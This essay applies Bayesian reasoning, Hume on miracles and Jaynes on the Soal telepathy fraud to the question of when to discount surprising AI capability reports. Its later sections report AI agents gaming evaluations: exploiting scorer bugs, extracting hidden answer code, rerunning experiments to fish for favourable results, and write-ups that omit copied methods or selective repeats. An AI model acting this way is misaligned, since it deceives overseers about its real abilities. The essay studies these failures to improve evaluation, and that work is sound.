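# When background theory is a fair reason to discount a reported AI capability

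## The argument for discounting and the terms it uses

Reports that an AI system can do something new sometimes conflict with what people already accept. A theorem may rule out the capability, the past rate of progress may suggest it is years away, or most researchers may believe that systems of that type cannot have it. Discounting such a report means giving it less weight than its evidence would otherwise justify. David Hume applied this reasoning to reports of miracles in 1748, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes later restated it in terms of probability.

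Here, a capability claim is a report that an AI system can do a specific thing under stated conditions. The background theory is whatever people accepted before the claim came out and now find in conflict with it.

Take an invented case. A company announces that its new model scored 70% on a test of hard problems with written answers. The best scores of the past three years were 5%, 10% and 15%, so anyone who extends the line expects about 20% this year. The argument for discounting the announcement goes as follows:

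1. The background theory (here, a steady rise of five points a year) is well supported.
2. If the theory holds, it is improbable that any model can do this yet.
3. A report like this one could arise from error even though the model cannot do it.
4. So error is the likelier explanation of the report.
5. So a reader may discount the claim.

Much of the difficulty comes from the argument's wording. "Well supported" means one thing for a theorem and another for three points on a chart. "The claim" refers to several claims at once, and "discount" can mean anything from doubting a report slightly to not reading it. The argument also moves from error being possible to error being more likely, and none of its first three steps justifies that move.

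### Language models and scale

Many of the disputed reports concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start as random values. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word (or fragment of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers don't write in the rules of grammar or arithmetic, so they discover what a new model can do more than they design it, a point that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes in its explainer on emergent abilities.

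Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of text and computation used to train it. As scale increases, the average error in predicting text falls smoothly, and researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this decline. Scores on particular tasks improve less smoothly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps, which some call emergent abilities, reflect a sudden change in the model or only the scoring method. The jump from 8% to 80% also spans a thirteenfold increase in parameters, with no model in between.

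### What a score has to do with a capability

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability is harder to define. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried" (their quotation marks). "Reliably" excludes luck. A program that outputs random words will eventually print a correct proof, but that wouldn't show it can do mathematics. The condition about trying allows for a model that has an ability but doesn't display it, since a model may fail a question only because the prompt was badly worded.

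*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to test. It counts a capability as present if the model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a forecast of 20% would be a forecast of no ability, because guessing earns 20%. Guessing earns almost nothing on the invented test, so 20% there would already show partial ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present and robustly present. A score of 70% supports partial presence, so a journalist who writes that the model "can solve" such problems is claiming robust presence without further evidence.

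With these definitions in hand, the company's announcement comes apart into three claims.

A reported score of 70% is *real* if someone ran the test under the stated conditions and the model got 70% of the answers right. It isn't real if the grading program had a fault or the company quietly picked the best of fifty runs. A second team with access to the model and the test can usually determine whether the score is real.

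Whether a score shows the ability is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Rerunning the test does not help much, because a benchmark can yield the same score every time while systematically missing part of the ability (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Harding and Sharadin describe a model told to output 57 whatever the question. Asked for the sum of 23 and 34, it answers correctly without adding. They also imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen each one with its label. His record is evidence that he recognises those vases. A model whose training text contained the test questions is in much the same position.

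Researchers often blur this distinction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, opens by complaining that they report benchmark results as if these were general capabilities. Researchers also have no single agreed way to check construct validity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two standard tests of it, one structural and one predictive, to the same economic benchmarks and got opposite results on whether the benchmarks measure anything distinct from general test-taking skill.

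*The ability breaks the trend* only if the earlier points on the chart measured the same thing under the same conditions. Last year's models may have answered unaided, while the new one used a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when such software becomes complex enough, evaluators should treat the combination as a new model. Or the earlier scores may have been too low. CSET notes that evaluations can generally show the presence of a capability but not its absence, and that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Suppose last year's model would have scored 55% with this year's prompt. The new model's 70% is still accurate and shows a real ability, but ability has risen by 15 points in the year, not the 55 that the chart shows.

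A background theory need not count equally against all three. A line drawn through past scores makes the 70% itself surprising, so someone who trusts the line has to doubt the number or find some way in which this score differs from the three before it. The opinion that language models only recombine their training text is compatible with any score but rules out one interpretation of it. Someone who holds that opinion can accept the 70% and suspect that the questions had leaked.

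### Four kinds of background theory

A proven theorem is the strongest kind of background theory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A report that a model can do this is false, however impressive the demonstration. But the theorem only justifies discounting a report if it covers the reported capability. A model that gives the right answer for 99% of the programs people write would not contradict Turing's proof, and a careless reader could easily misapply the theorem and discount a true report.

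Physical laws come next. No signal can travel faster than light, which needs about 21 milliseconds to get from London to Chicago. If a firm reports that its trading system in Chicago responds to unexpected news from London within 5 milliseconds, it makes sense to check the clocks first. A physical law rests on observation and could in principle be wrong, but physicists have tested this one in many settings unrelated to trading systems or AI, and one firm's report is weak evidence against those tests.

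A fitted trend is much weaker. It summarises past measurements, so its reliability depends on how many there are, how close they lie to the line and whether whatever drove them continues. The invented report conflicts with a theory of this kind. The standard way to measure this conflict is as a discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what extrapolation would predict. (AI Impacts is a research group that has searched the history of technology for such jumps; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, progress had run at two units a year, and a new development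 reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since only five years had passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

The invented model scored 55 points above last year's best. At five points a year, that is 11 years of progress in one year, or a ten-year discontinuity by the same method. AI Impacts treats ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity and a hundred for a large one. It also reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because when the data are sparse or scattered, a new point that misses the line should not be very surprising. A line through three points probably would not count as an established trend. So although 20% was the best single guess, 70% may have been less improbable than the neat chart made it look.

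General opinion about what such systems can do is the weakest kind, and perhaps the most common. It seldom comes with a number, so it is hard to say how improbable it makes a reported capability. When people have put numbers on their opinions, the record is mixed. CSET describes forecasting competitions, run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which researchers in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would perform on certain tasks by 2022. The forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

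### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the way to combine what one believed beforehand with the evidence of the report. Its odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before anyone considers the report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains that a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because a report that is equally probable either way is no evidence.

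Suppose the trend leads a reader to put the chance that the new model has the ability at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and suppose the announcement is ten times as probable if the model has the ability as if it lacks it. Then

1/19 × 10 = 10/19, a probability of about 34%.

A reader who had no trend to rely on and started at even odds would have reached odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The discount is the drop from 91% to 34%.

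On these figures, error is the likelier explanation, at 66%. If errors of this kind were much rarer, so that the announcement was 900 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the same prior odds would become 900 to 19, a probability of about 98% that the claim is true. Error would then no longer be the likelier explanation, even though the trend is just as well supported, the capability was just as improbable beforehand, and error is still possible. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how often reports like this one arise from error, and a critic who says only that mistakes happen has not supplied it.

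"The claim is false" is also a collection of error hypotheses, each a specific way in which the report could have come about anyway, such as leaked questions, a faulty grader or undisclosed human help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows how to combine them. Each error hypothesis contributes the ratio of its prior probability to the claim's, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis to its probability under the claim. The sum of these products is the odds against the claim. An investigator who rules out leaked questions removes only that term from the sum. Because nobody can be sure of having listed every error hypothesis, the sum is a lower bound on the odds against the claim. This helps the sceptic a little, but less than sceptics sometimes suppose, because nobody can estimate the probability of an error they can't describe.

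### Four things "discounting" can mean

A reader who discounts the company's announcement might lower her confidence (from 91% to 34% in the example), suspend judgement until someone else has run the test, look into the report and then reject it as false, or refuse to look at all. Psychologists have long treated such responses as separate. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) distinguishes seven, including ignoring the data, rejecting them as the product of bad method, chance or fraud, and setting them aside in the hope that the theory will explain them later.

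Where its premises hold, the five-step argument directly supports lower confidence in the reported capability. At a probability of 34%, suspending judgement is also reasonable, particularly if the test is easy to rerun. Rejecting the claim as false would require a specific, identified error or a far lower probability, since a one-in-three chance of being true is a poor basis for calling something false.

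Refusing to look is the hardest of the four to justify this way. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, no evidence can change prior odds of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The prior odds can fairly be set at zero for a program that decides every case of Turing's problem, but not for a score of 70% where a line through three points gave 20%. At any prior above zero, even one in a million, a large enough likelihood ratio will make the claim probable, and the only way to learn how large the ratio is is to read the report. A busy person may still decline to read it to save time, but she is then left with no view on whether the model can solve the problems.

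## Prior improbability set against the chance of error

The five-step argument lacks a premise about how often reports of a given kind are false. In his essay "Of Miracles", Hume offered a rule for using such a premise. He argued that people learn from experience how far to trust a witness, just as they learn that the dead stay dead. If a witness says he saw a dead man come back to life, some of that experience supports his report and some counts against it, and a reasonable person goes by whichever is stronger. Hume's maxim is that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" that the witness reports, where "more miraculous" means less probable.

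Hume was writing about religion, but the philosopher Millican points out in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* that he treated a miracle as the extreme case of an improbable event, so his maxim ought to work for other surprising reports too. Millican tries it on a medical test. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and the test for it is 99.9% accurate, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. Fred tests positive. Most people would conclude that he almost certainly has the condition.

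If a billion people took the test, a thousand would have the condition, and 999 of those would test positive. So would 999,999 of the healthy people. Fred, who tested positive, therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. His result is much more likely to be a mistake, because the test errs once in a thousand times and only one person in a million has the condition.

Let m be the probability of the event and f the probability that a report of this kind is false. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f), and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. The true report is more probable exactly when f is smaller than m, which is Hume's maxim in symbols.

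### The lottery objection

Richard Price replied to Hume in 1768 with an everyday counterexample. If a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 has won a lottery with a million tickets, the prior chance of that ticket winning was one in a million, and newspapers make mistakes far more often than that. People rightly believe such reports, even though Hume's maxim implies that they shouldn't.

They are right because a newspaper that gets the number wrong could print any of the other numbers. Say it errs 5% of the time and each wrong number is equally likely. The probability that 11,423 won and the paper says so is 0.95 in a million. The probability that another ticket won and the paper printed 11,423 by mistake is 0.05 in a million, since only a tiny share of its mistakes would land on that number. The report is 19 times as likely to be true as false, so it is 95% probable. The answer would be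 the same with ten tickets or ten billion. The condition that f be smaller than m fails here because it counts all the newspaper's possible mistakes against this one report.

Millican gives a similar example from the BBC. In 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even a listener who thought that one BBC report in twenty contained a mistake would have been right to believe this one. If a favourite had won an ordinary race, an announcer would be very unlikely to invent a story with that particular horse, jockey and accident.

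The objection depends on errors being spread over many possible reports, so it fails if a friend who holds ticket 11,423 calls to say he has won. His prior chance of winning is still one in a million, but if he is joking or has misread his ticket, he will still name 11,423. If one ticket-holder in 10,000 would make such a call without having won, the odds are 100 to 1 against his having won. Price partly recognized this, conceding that improbable events can make testimony less credible when they tempt people to deceive.

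A company's announcement of a record benchmark score is closer to the friend on the telephone than to the newspaper, because many of the things that go wrong in AI tests, such as leaked questions or reporting only the best of fifty runs, push the score up. A typing error in a table, by contrast, could turn a true score of 20% into almost any number, so it is a poor explanation of a reported 70%.

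### Earman's criticism and Millican's defence

In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, the philosopher of science Earman (1993) restates Hume's maxim in terms of probability. To say that the falsehood of the testimony would be the greater miracle is to say that, given the testimony, the miracle is more than 50% probable. On this reading the maxim is true but not very informative. In 1993 Earman did not consider that a fault in a general maxim, but in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) he called the original parts of Hume's essay almost wholly without merit.

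Earman's more serious charge is against Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against any miracle. If that means a probability of zero, no evidence could overturn a law of nature. Earman replies that physicists spend a great deal of money looking for events nobody has observed, such as the decay of a proton, which would be senseless if the probability were zero. He also thinks an adequate theory of evidence has to allow for good evidence of a resurrection or a UFO landing, while giving little credit to most actual reports of them.

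Millican answers both charges from Hume's text. In a letter of 1761 Hume wrote that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker, so a "proof" in his sense can't mean a probability of zero. Earman quotes the letter but leaves out that clause. In the maxim, Hume refers to testimony "of such a kind" and weighs the usual reliability of that kind, "considered apart and in itself", against the improbability of the event. This is the same comparison as between f and m in the medical test. It is far from trivial, since most people get Fred's case wrong by neglecting how rare the condition is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this mistake famous more than two centuries after Hume.

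Millican eventually revises the maxim, though, because it assumes that a given kind of witness is equally reliable whatever he reports. Price's lottery shows that this assumption is false. It is also false of someone looking across a foggy loch at dusk, who is much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than the reverse. Under Millican's revised maxim, testimony can establish a miracle only if the probability of getting such a report *when the miracle has not happened* is lower than the probability of the miracle.

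This brings him very close to Earman. By rearranging Bayes' rule, Earman finds that a report makes an event more probable than not when

prior probability of the event > P(report if false) × (1 − prior) / P(report if true).

For a very improbable event that a witness would almost certainly report if it happened, the terms after the multiplication sign come to about 1, which leaves Millican's revised maxim. Earman illustrates it with a devout witness and a miracle whose prior probability is one in a hundred million. The testimony makes the miracle probable only if such a witness would report it falsely less than once in a hundred million times. Earman agrees that believers deceive themselves and each other more often than that, but he denies that probability theory alone can prove it, since the rate of false reports is a fact about witnesses that has to be estimated.

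Earman and Millican still disagree about how much credit Hume deserves, but both would have a reader of AI news compare the prior probability of the reported capability with the probability that this particular report would have appeared if the system lacked that capability.

### Ten witnesses and one mistake

A single witness may be too weak to establish something very improbable, but several can do it together. Millican reports that Earman uses this point against Hume. Take an event with prior odds of one to a million and ten witnesses, each of whom is ten times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. If they err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

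1/1,000,000 × 10¹⁰ = 10,000.

None of the witnesses is especially good, since each would make a false report one time in ten, but the odds are now 10,000 to 1 in favour. Six such witnesses would have made the odds even, and a seventh would have made them 10 to 1 in favour.

This calculation depends on the ten reports being independent. Suppose that, if the event did not happen, there is still a 1% chance that a common cause led all ten people to report it, such as an agreed story or a conjuror they all watched. The probability of ten false reports is then at least 1%, rather than one in ten billion. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the ten reports together are at most 100 times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't. They raise prior odds of one to a million to at most one to 10,000, so the event is still very improbable.

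More witnesses barely help. With the same 1% chance of a common cause, two witnesses give a combined ratio of about 50, three give about 91, and ten or more give almost exactly 100. To reach even odds, an investigator would have to reduce the chance of a shared error to about one in a million, which is much harder than finding another witness.

Millican argues that witnesses must be independent and that the person weighing their testimony must know they are. When the followers of one religion all report a miracle in its favour, collusion or a shared delusion will nearly always be more probable than the miracle. Earman had written that arranging for witnesses to be independent is not difficult in principle. Millican finds this puzzling and asks whether anyone is supposed to set up a rigorous experiment and then wait for a miracle.

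People can rerun a test of an AI system whenever they like, so they can gather many reports of a capability to weigh against its prior improbability. But reports count separately only if their errors are independent. Ten newspapers that repeat one company's announcement count as one report. If ten teams separately run a model on the same leaked questions, they provide ten confirmations of the score, but the leak is a shared source of error about whether the model has the ability.

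### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 correct guesses

In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer at London University, tested a woman called Gloria Stewart for telepathy. On each trial she guessed which of five cards another person had as the target. In 37,100 trials, guessing should have given her about 7,420 right answers, and chance would typically move that total up or down by about 77 (the standard deviation). Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman reported 9,410. That is 25.4% instead of 20%, which over so many trials is about 25.8 standard deviations above what chance would produce.

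Jaynes analyses the case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. He finds that if chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the posterior probability of telepathy would be a decimal beginning with more than a hundred nines, unless its prior probability were extraordinarily small. A researcher who makes this calculation will be angry and dismayed when other scientists still don't believe him.

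But someone may have made errors in the records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, the experimenters may have left out her bad days, or someone may have made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all such explanations "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and thinks one could come up with about a hundred that aren't too far-fetched. Any of them could have produced 9,410 hits about as easily as real telepathy could.

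Jaynes's own prior for telepathy was about one in ten billion. If a reader shares it and gives deception, in all its forms, one chance in a thousand, she assigns almost all the remaining probability to chance. The results rule out chance, so its probability is redistributed to the other explanations in proportion to their priors. Deception rises from one in a thousand to near certainty, while the same thousandfold increase brings telepathy to one in ten million. Another 37,100 trials in which Mrs Stewart was equally successful would not have changed either figure noticeably, because there was no probability left to take from chance.

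Jaynes says that the evidence meant to persuade people of telepathy instead persuades them of deception. Anyone who wants to convince them has to make the total prior probability of deception lower than that of telepathy, and a higher score does not help with that.

Jaynes knew that sceptics who reason this way are sometimes wrong. When the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as ignorant folklore, because stones falling from the sky made no sense to anyone who knew mechanics. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in France in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes met similar disbelief himself. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a way to find frequencies in noisy signals that improved on the resolution of the usual method by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement,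 but other researchers thought it more likely that the two were charlatans. Those researchers accepted the result after Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away the programs and let doubters try them on their own data.

Soal faked results, but the best-known evidence concerns another of his subjects, Basil Shackleton, whom he tested between 1941 and 1943. Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, describes how those experiments lost credibility over more than twenty years. Soal admitted that he had lost the original records. One participant had seen him changing ones into fours and fives on the sheets, and in 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of this in three of the 40 sittings. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long runs of target digits with extra digits inserted, and that the extra digits were nearly always hits. According to *The ESP Experiments of Soal*,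 Shackleton's scores fall to chance without them.

Markwick and Donald West began examining Mrs Stewart's records in 2000 and published their findings in 2018 in the proceedings of the Society for Psychical Research. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, they found that most of the score sheets and nearly all the sheets of guesses were altered copies that Soal had made years after the experiments, some with forged signatures. On the few original score sheets, he had changed many of the target digits.

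The crudest of these changes did not affect Mrs Stewart's score. Soal's target list had too few repeated digits to be properly random, and he was covering that up. Markwick also noticed oddities of ink and alignment in digits that had produced hits, and she suggested that Soal had left some targets faint and filled them in once he knew the guesses. This is good evidence of tampering, though she had to reconstruct how he produced the high scores. Psi Encyclopedia concludes that nobody can trust any of the Stewart experiments. (It counts just over 33,000 guesses where Jaynes has 37,100, perhaps because it includes only those made under the usual conditions.)

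George R. Price, an American scientist unconnected with the lottery objection, had suspected Soal long before. He believed in telepathy until he read Hume, according to Time magazine. In 1955 he argued in *Science* that any results which error could not explain must come from fraud or from mildly abnormal mental conditions. Meehl and Scriven (1956), in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, objected that this would follow only if telepathy conflicted with modern science and modern science were complete and correct, and they denied both. They also called the accusation irresponsible, because Price had not tried to verify it and any experiment *might* be fraudulent. Price, in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment*, rejected their account of his argument and repeated that only "an adequate experiment" would impress him. But six years before Markwick published her evidence, Price (1972) wrote in a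 short letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal*, that he suspected he had been unfair to Soal.

Price's 1955 suspicion of fraud by Soal was correct, but Jaynes's calculation would not have justified confidence in it. If the prior for telepathy is low enough, the calculation makes deception almost certain, though Jaynes's definition of deception includes honest mistakes. Concluding that Soal himself committed fraud requires evidence about him. At the time, Price could justify only his disbelief in the result and his demand for a better experiment.

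### How far a report can raise the odds

Jaynes's point has a simple general form. Let C be the claim that a model has some ability. Let E be the possibility that it lacks the ability and something has gone wrong that would produce a report R saying that it has. Bayes' rule gives

P(C given R) / P(E given R) = P(C) / P(E) × P(R given C) / P(R given E).

If the ability and the error would each produce the report with near certainty, the last fraction is about 1 and drops out:

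posterior odds = prior probability of the claim / prior probability of the error.

If the model lacks the ability and no error has occurred, there is no such report, so that possibility can be ruled out as well. If an error would be certain to produce the report, the odds in favour of the claim therefore cannot rise above this ratio, however high the score or however many questions the model answered.

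If a reader thought an ability 1% probable before the announcement, and there was a 5% chance of an error that would yield the same announcement, the odds that the claim is true are about 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. She should take the claim much more seriously than before but still expect it to be false.

Suppose an outside team then audits the test and finds nothing wrong. If the audit would have caught 49 out of every 50 such errors, the chance of an undetected one is 0.1%. The odds in favor of the claim become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. An audit that would have caught only half of the errors leaves a 2.5% chance of an undetected one, and the probability of the claim is only about 29%. Neither audit provides new information about the model's score. "An independent team checked the results" could describe either audit, so it matters which errors the team could have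 found.

The other way past the ceiling is to find evidence that the error would probably not have produced. Suppose the whole 5% is the risk that the questions had leaked into the training text, and the model does just as well on new questions of the same difficulty. If a model that had only memorised the old questions would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing that, the odds that the capability is real rise from 1:5 to 4:1. Testing the model on a thousand more of the old questions would not have changed the odds.

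People will differ in their estimates of both the prior probability of the claim and the chance of error. Someone who thought the ability 5% probable beforehand, and agrees about the 5% chance of error, gets 50% where the first reader got 17%. They could argue about scaling trends for a long time without settling the difference. After the better audit, the second reader is at 98% and the first at 91%, so their disagreement hardly matters. This seems to me the strongest practical reason to work on the chance of error before the prior.

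### Extraordinary claims and new ones

People who discount a report often quote the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in a 1979 book. Laplace had already written that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs. Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people therefore now use the saying against anything outside the mainstream.

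Probability theory gives a fairly exact meaning to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim with a very low prior probability needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are one to a million, the ratio must be a million to reach even odds, while a claim with a prior probability of 5% needs a ratio of only 19. Evidence with a very high ratio can look ordinary. A newspaper report that ticket 11,423 won the lottery has a likelihood ratio of about 19 million, because a paper would so rarely print that number by mistake.

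Deming prefers a stricter definition, which he finds in Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if there is a massive amount of evidence for its opposite. It would be extraordinary to claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when someone lets go of it, because people have watched lead fall countless times. The claim that somebody could build a flying machine heavier than air was new, but it was never extraordinary in this sense, because the stones people had watched fall had no engines or wings.

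This distinction is useful, but Deming goes on to treat evidence as a matter of counting. He says that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that it floats. I doubt that, because the strength of observations depends on how easily they could have come about if the claim were false. A million and one reports from people who had all watched the same conjuror would establish nothing, while a single piece of lead that hung in the air for a week as hostile physicists examined it would establish a good deal.

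Deming is also too strict in requiring contrary evidence to be the exact opposite of the evidence for a claim. He says of cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at ordinary temperatures, that if an experimenter changes even one condition and then succeeds, the earlier failures no longer count, leaving one result in favour and none against. By that rule, a success with a slightly larger beaker would cancel a thousand earlier failures. Failures under similar conditions are still evidence, though they are weaker evidence the more the conditions differ.

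A jump in AI capability is mostly like the flying machine rather than the floating lead. A new model has different parameters and often a different harness, and nobody has watched it fail. Someone who says that a reported jump contradicts all experience is treating the failures of last year's models as failures of the new one.

The trend is still relevant, because every point on the chart came from a model that was new at the time. If each of those landed near the line, that is some evidence that the next one will too. But three or even twenty earlier models are much weaker evidence than a million falling stones. They can't justify a prior of one in a million for a large jump, but they might justify one of 5% or 1%, which a careful test can overcome.

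A capability claim *can* be extraordinary in Deming's sense, with a mass of evidence for the exact opposite. This would be the case if several independent teams had run a model on a fixed set of problems thousands of times, it had never scored above 10%, and its developer then announced that the same model, with the same harness and instructions, scored 70% on them. It would be reasonable to assume a mistake until somebody found out what had changed. If the developer added that the model now had a tool for running code, most of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

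## How false reports of AI capability come about

A reader who discounts a surprising report assumes that error could have produced it. She needs to know how often such errors occur and how large they can be, because an error that adds three points to a score is a poor explanation for a fifty-point jump. The causes of several recent misleading reports are well documented.

### Answers seen in training

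Researchers speak of contamination when a model has already met a test's questions or answers in its training text. If it knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions, and its real ability gets a share *a* of the others right, its score will be

s + (1 − s) × a.

A model with a real ability of 20% would score 70% only if *s* were 62.5%, so a leak of a few questions wouldn't be enough.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, encountered contamination in a test it had designed to avoid it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which asks AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools) to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compares their inventions with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for two of the models,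 Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to have seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

Neither Fable 5's method nor Sol's came close to the human result. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%.

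While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score. It built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of the score. Anyone who saw only the three results would have concluded that Astra was the best at inventing methods. That may be true, but this test is no evidence of it. Astra still fell short of the published result, so a model can recall a method and fail to make it work.

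### Exploiting the scorer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia's processors. The company claimed it could deliver 10–100× performance gains over ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard programming library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Users then tried the system, and one found that it made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch report.

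Sakana's system generated many kernels and built on those that scored well, so it could find any fault in the scoring program by chance and then keep the kernels that exploited it. Within days Sakana admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels skip the check for correctness. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar trick. The scoring program works out the right answer, runs the kernel and then reads the kernel's output from memory. If the program reads the place where the right answer is already stored, a kernel that does nothing will pass extremely fast.

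Sakana apologised, tightened its evaluation code and promised a revised paper (the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces its statement). The newsletter Import AI (2025) still described some of the system's results as impressive. The correction removed the evidence for the advertised speed-ups but did not show that the system could never write a fast kernel.

Background theory could have helped here. A processor that reads two trillion bytes a second needs at least 5 milliseconds to read ten billion bytes. A kernel that has to read that much but reportedly finishes in half a millisecond hasn't done the work, even if the scoring program passes it. Because this limit comes from the hardware rather than from a trend, it justifies rejecting the report outright. It also suggests where to look for the fault.

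Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, and it is not unique to Sakana. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to detect it, found explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Reward hacking can also prevent a careful evaluator from getting a usable number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

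METR (2026) normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

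METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable when a test cannot distinguish 11 hours from 270, but Sol's 11.3-hour figure should not then count as further evidence for the trend. The strict rule may also understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

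### The best of several attempts

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question on a 100-question test correctly. Luck will typically move its score by about 4 points from one run to the next, and the best of fifty runs will average about 29%. A company that publishes only that run overstates the model's ability by about nine points. That is enough to change the ranking of two close rivals, but far too little to explain a reported score of 70%.

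Keeping the best attempt at each *question* is much more powerful. If a question counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the same model's expected score is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Researchers often publish scores based on several attempts, which is fine if they label them as such. The mistake is comparing 67% from five attempts with last year's 20% from one.

In Epoch's test, the agents themselves selected the favorable results. When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion,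 but they excluded the gains either way.

Measuring random variation can prevent it from misleading people. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar contest and gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

An agent can also be selective about its reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the people who wrote that paper grade the result. The two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents had consulted several automated reviewing tools. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in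 their final reports.

### What the harness contributes

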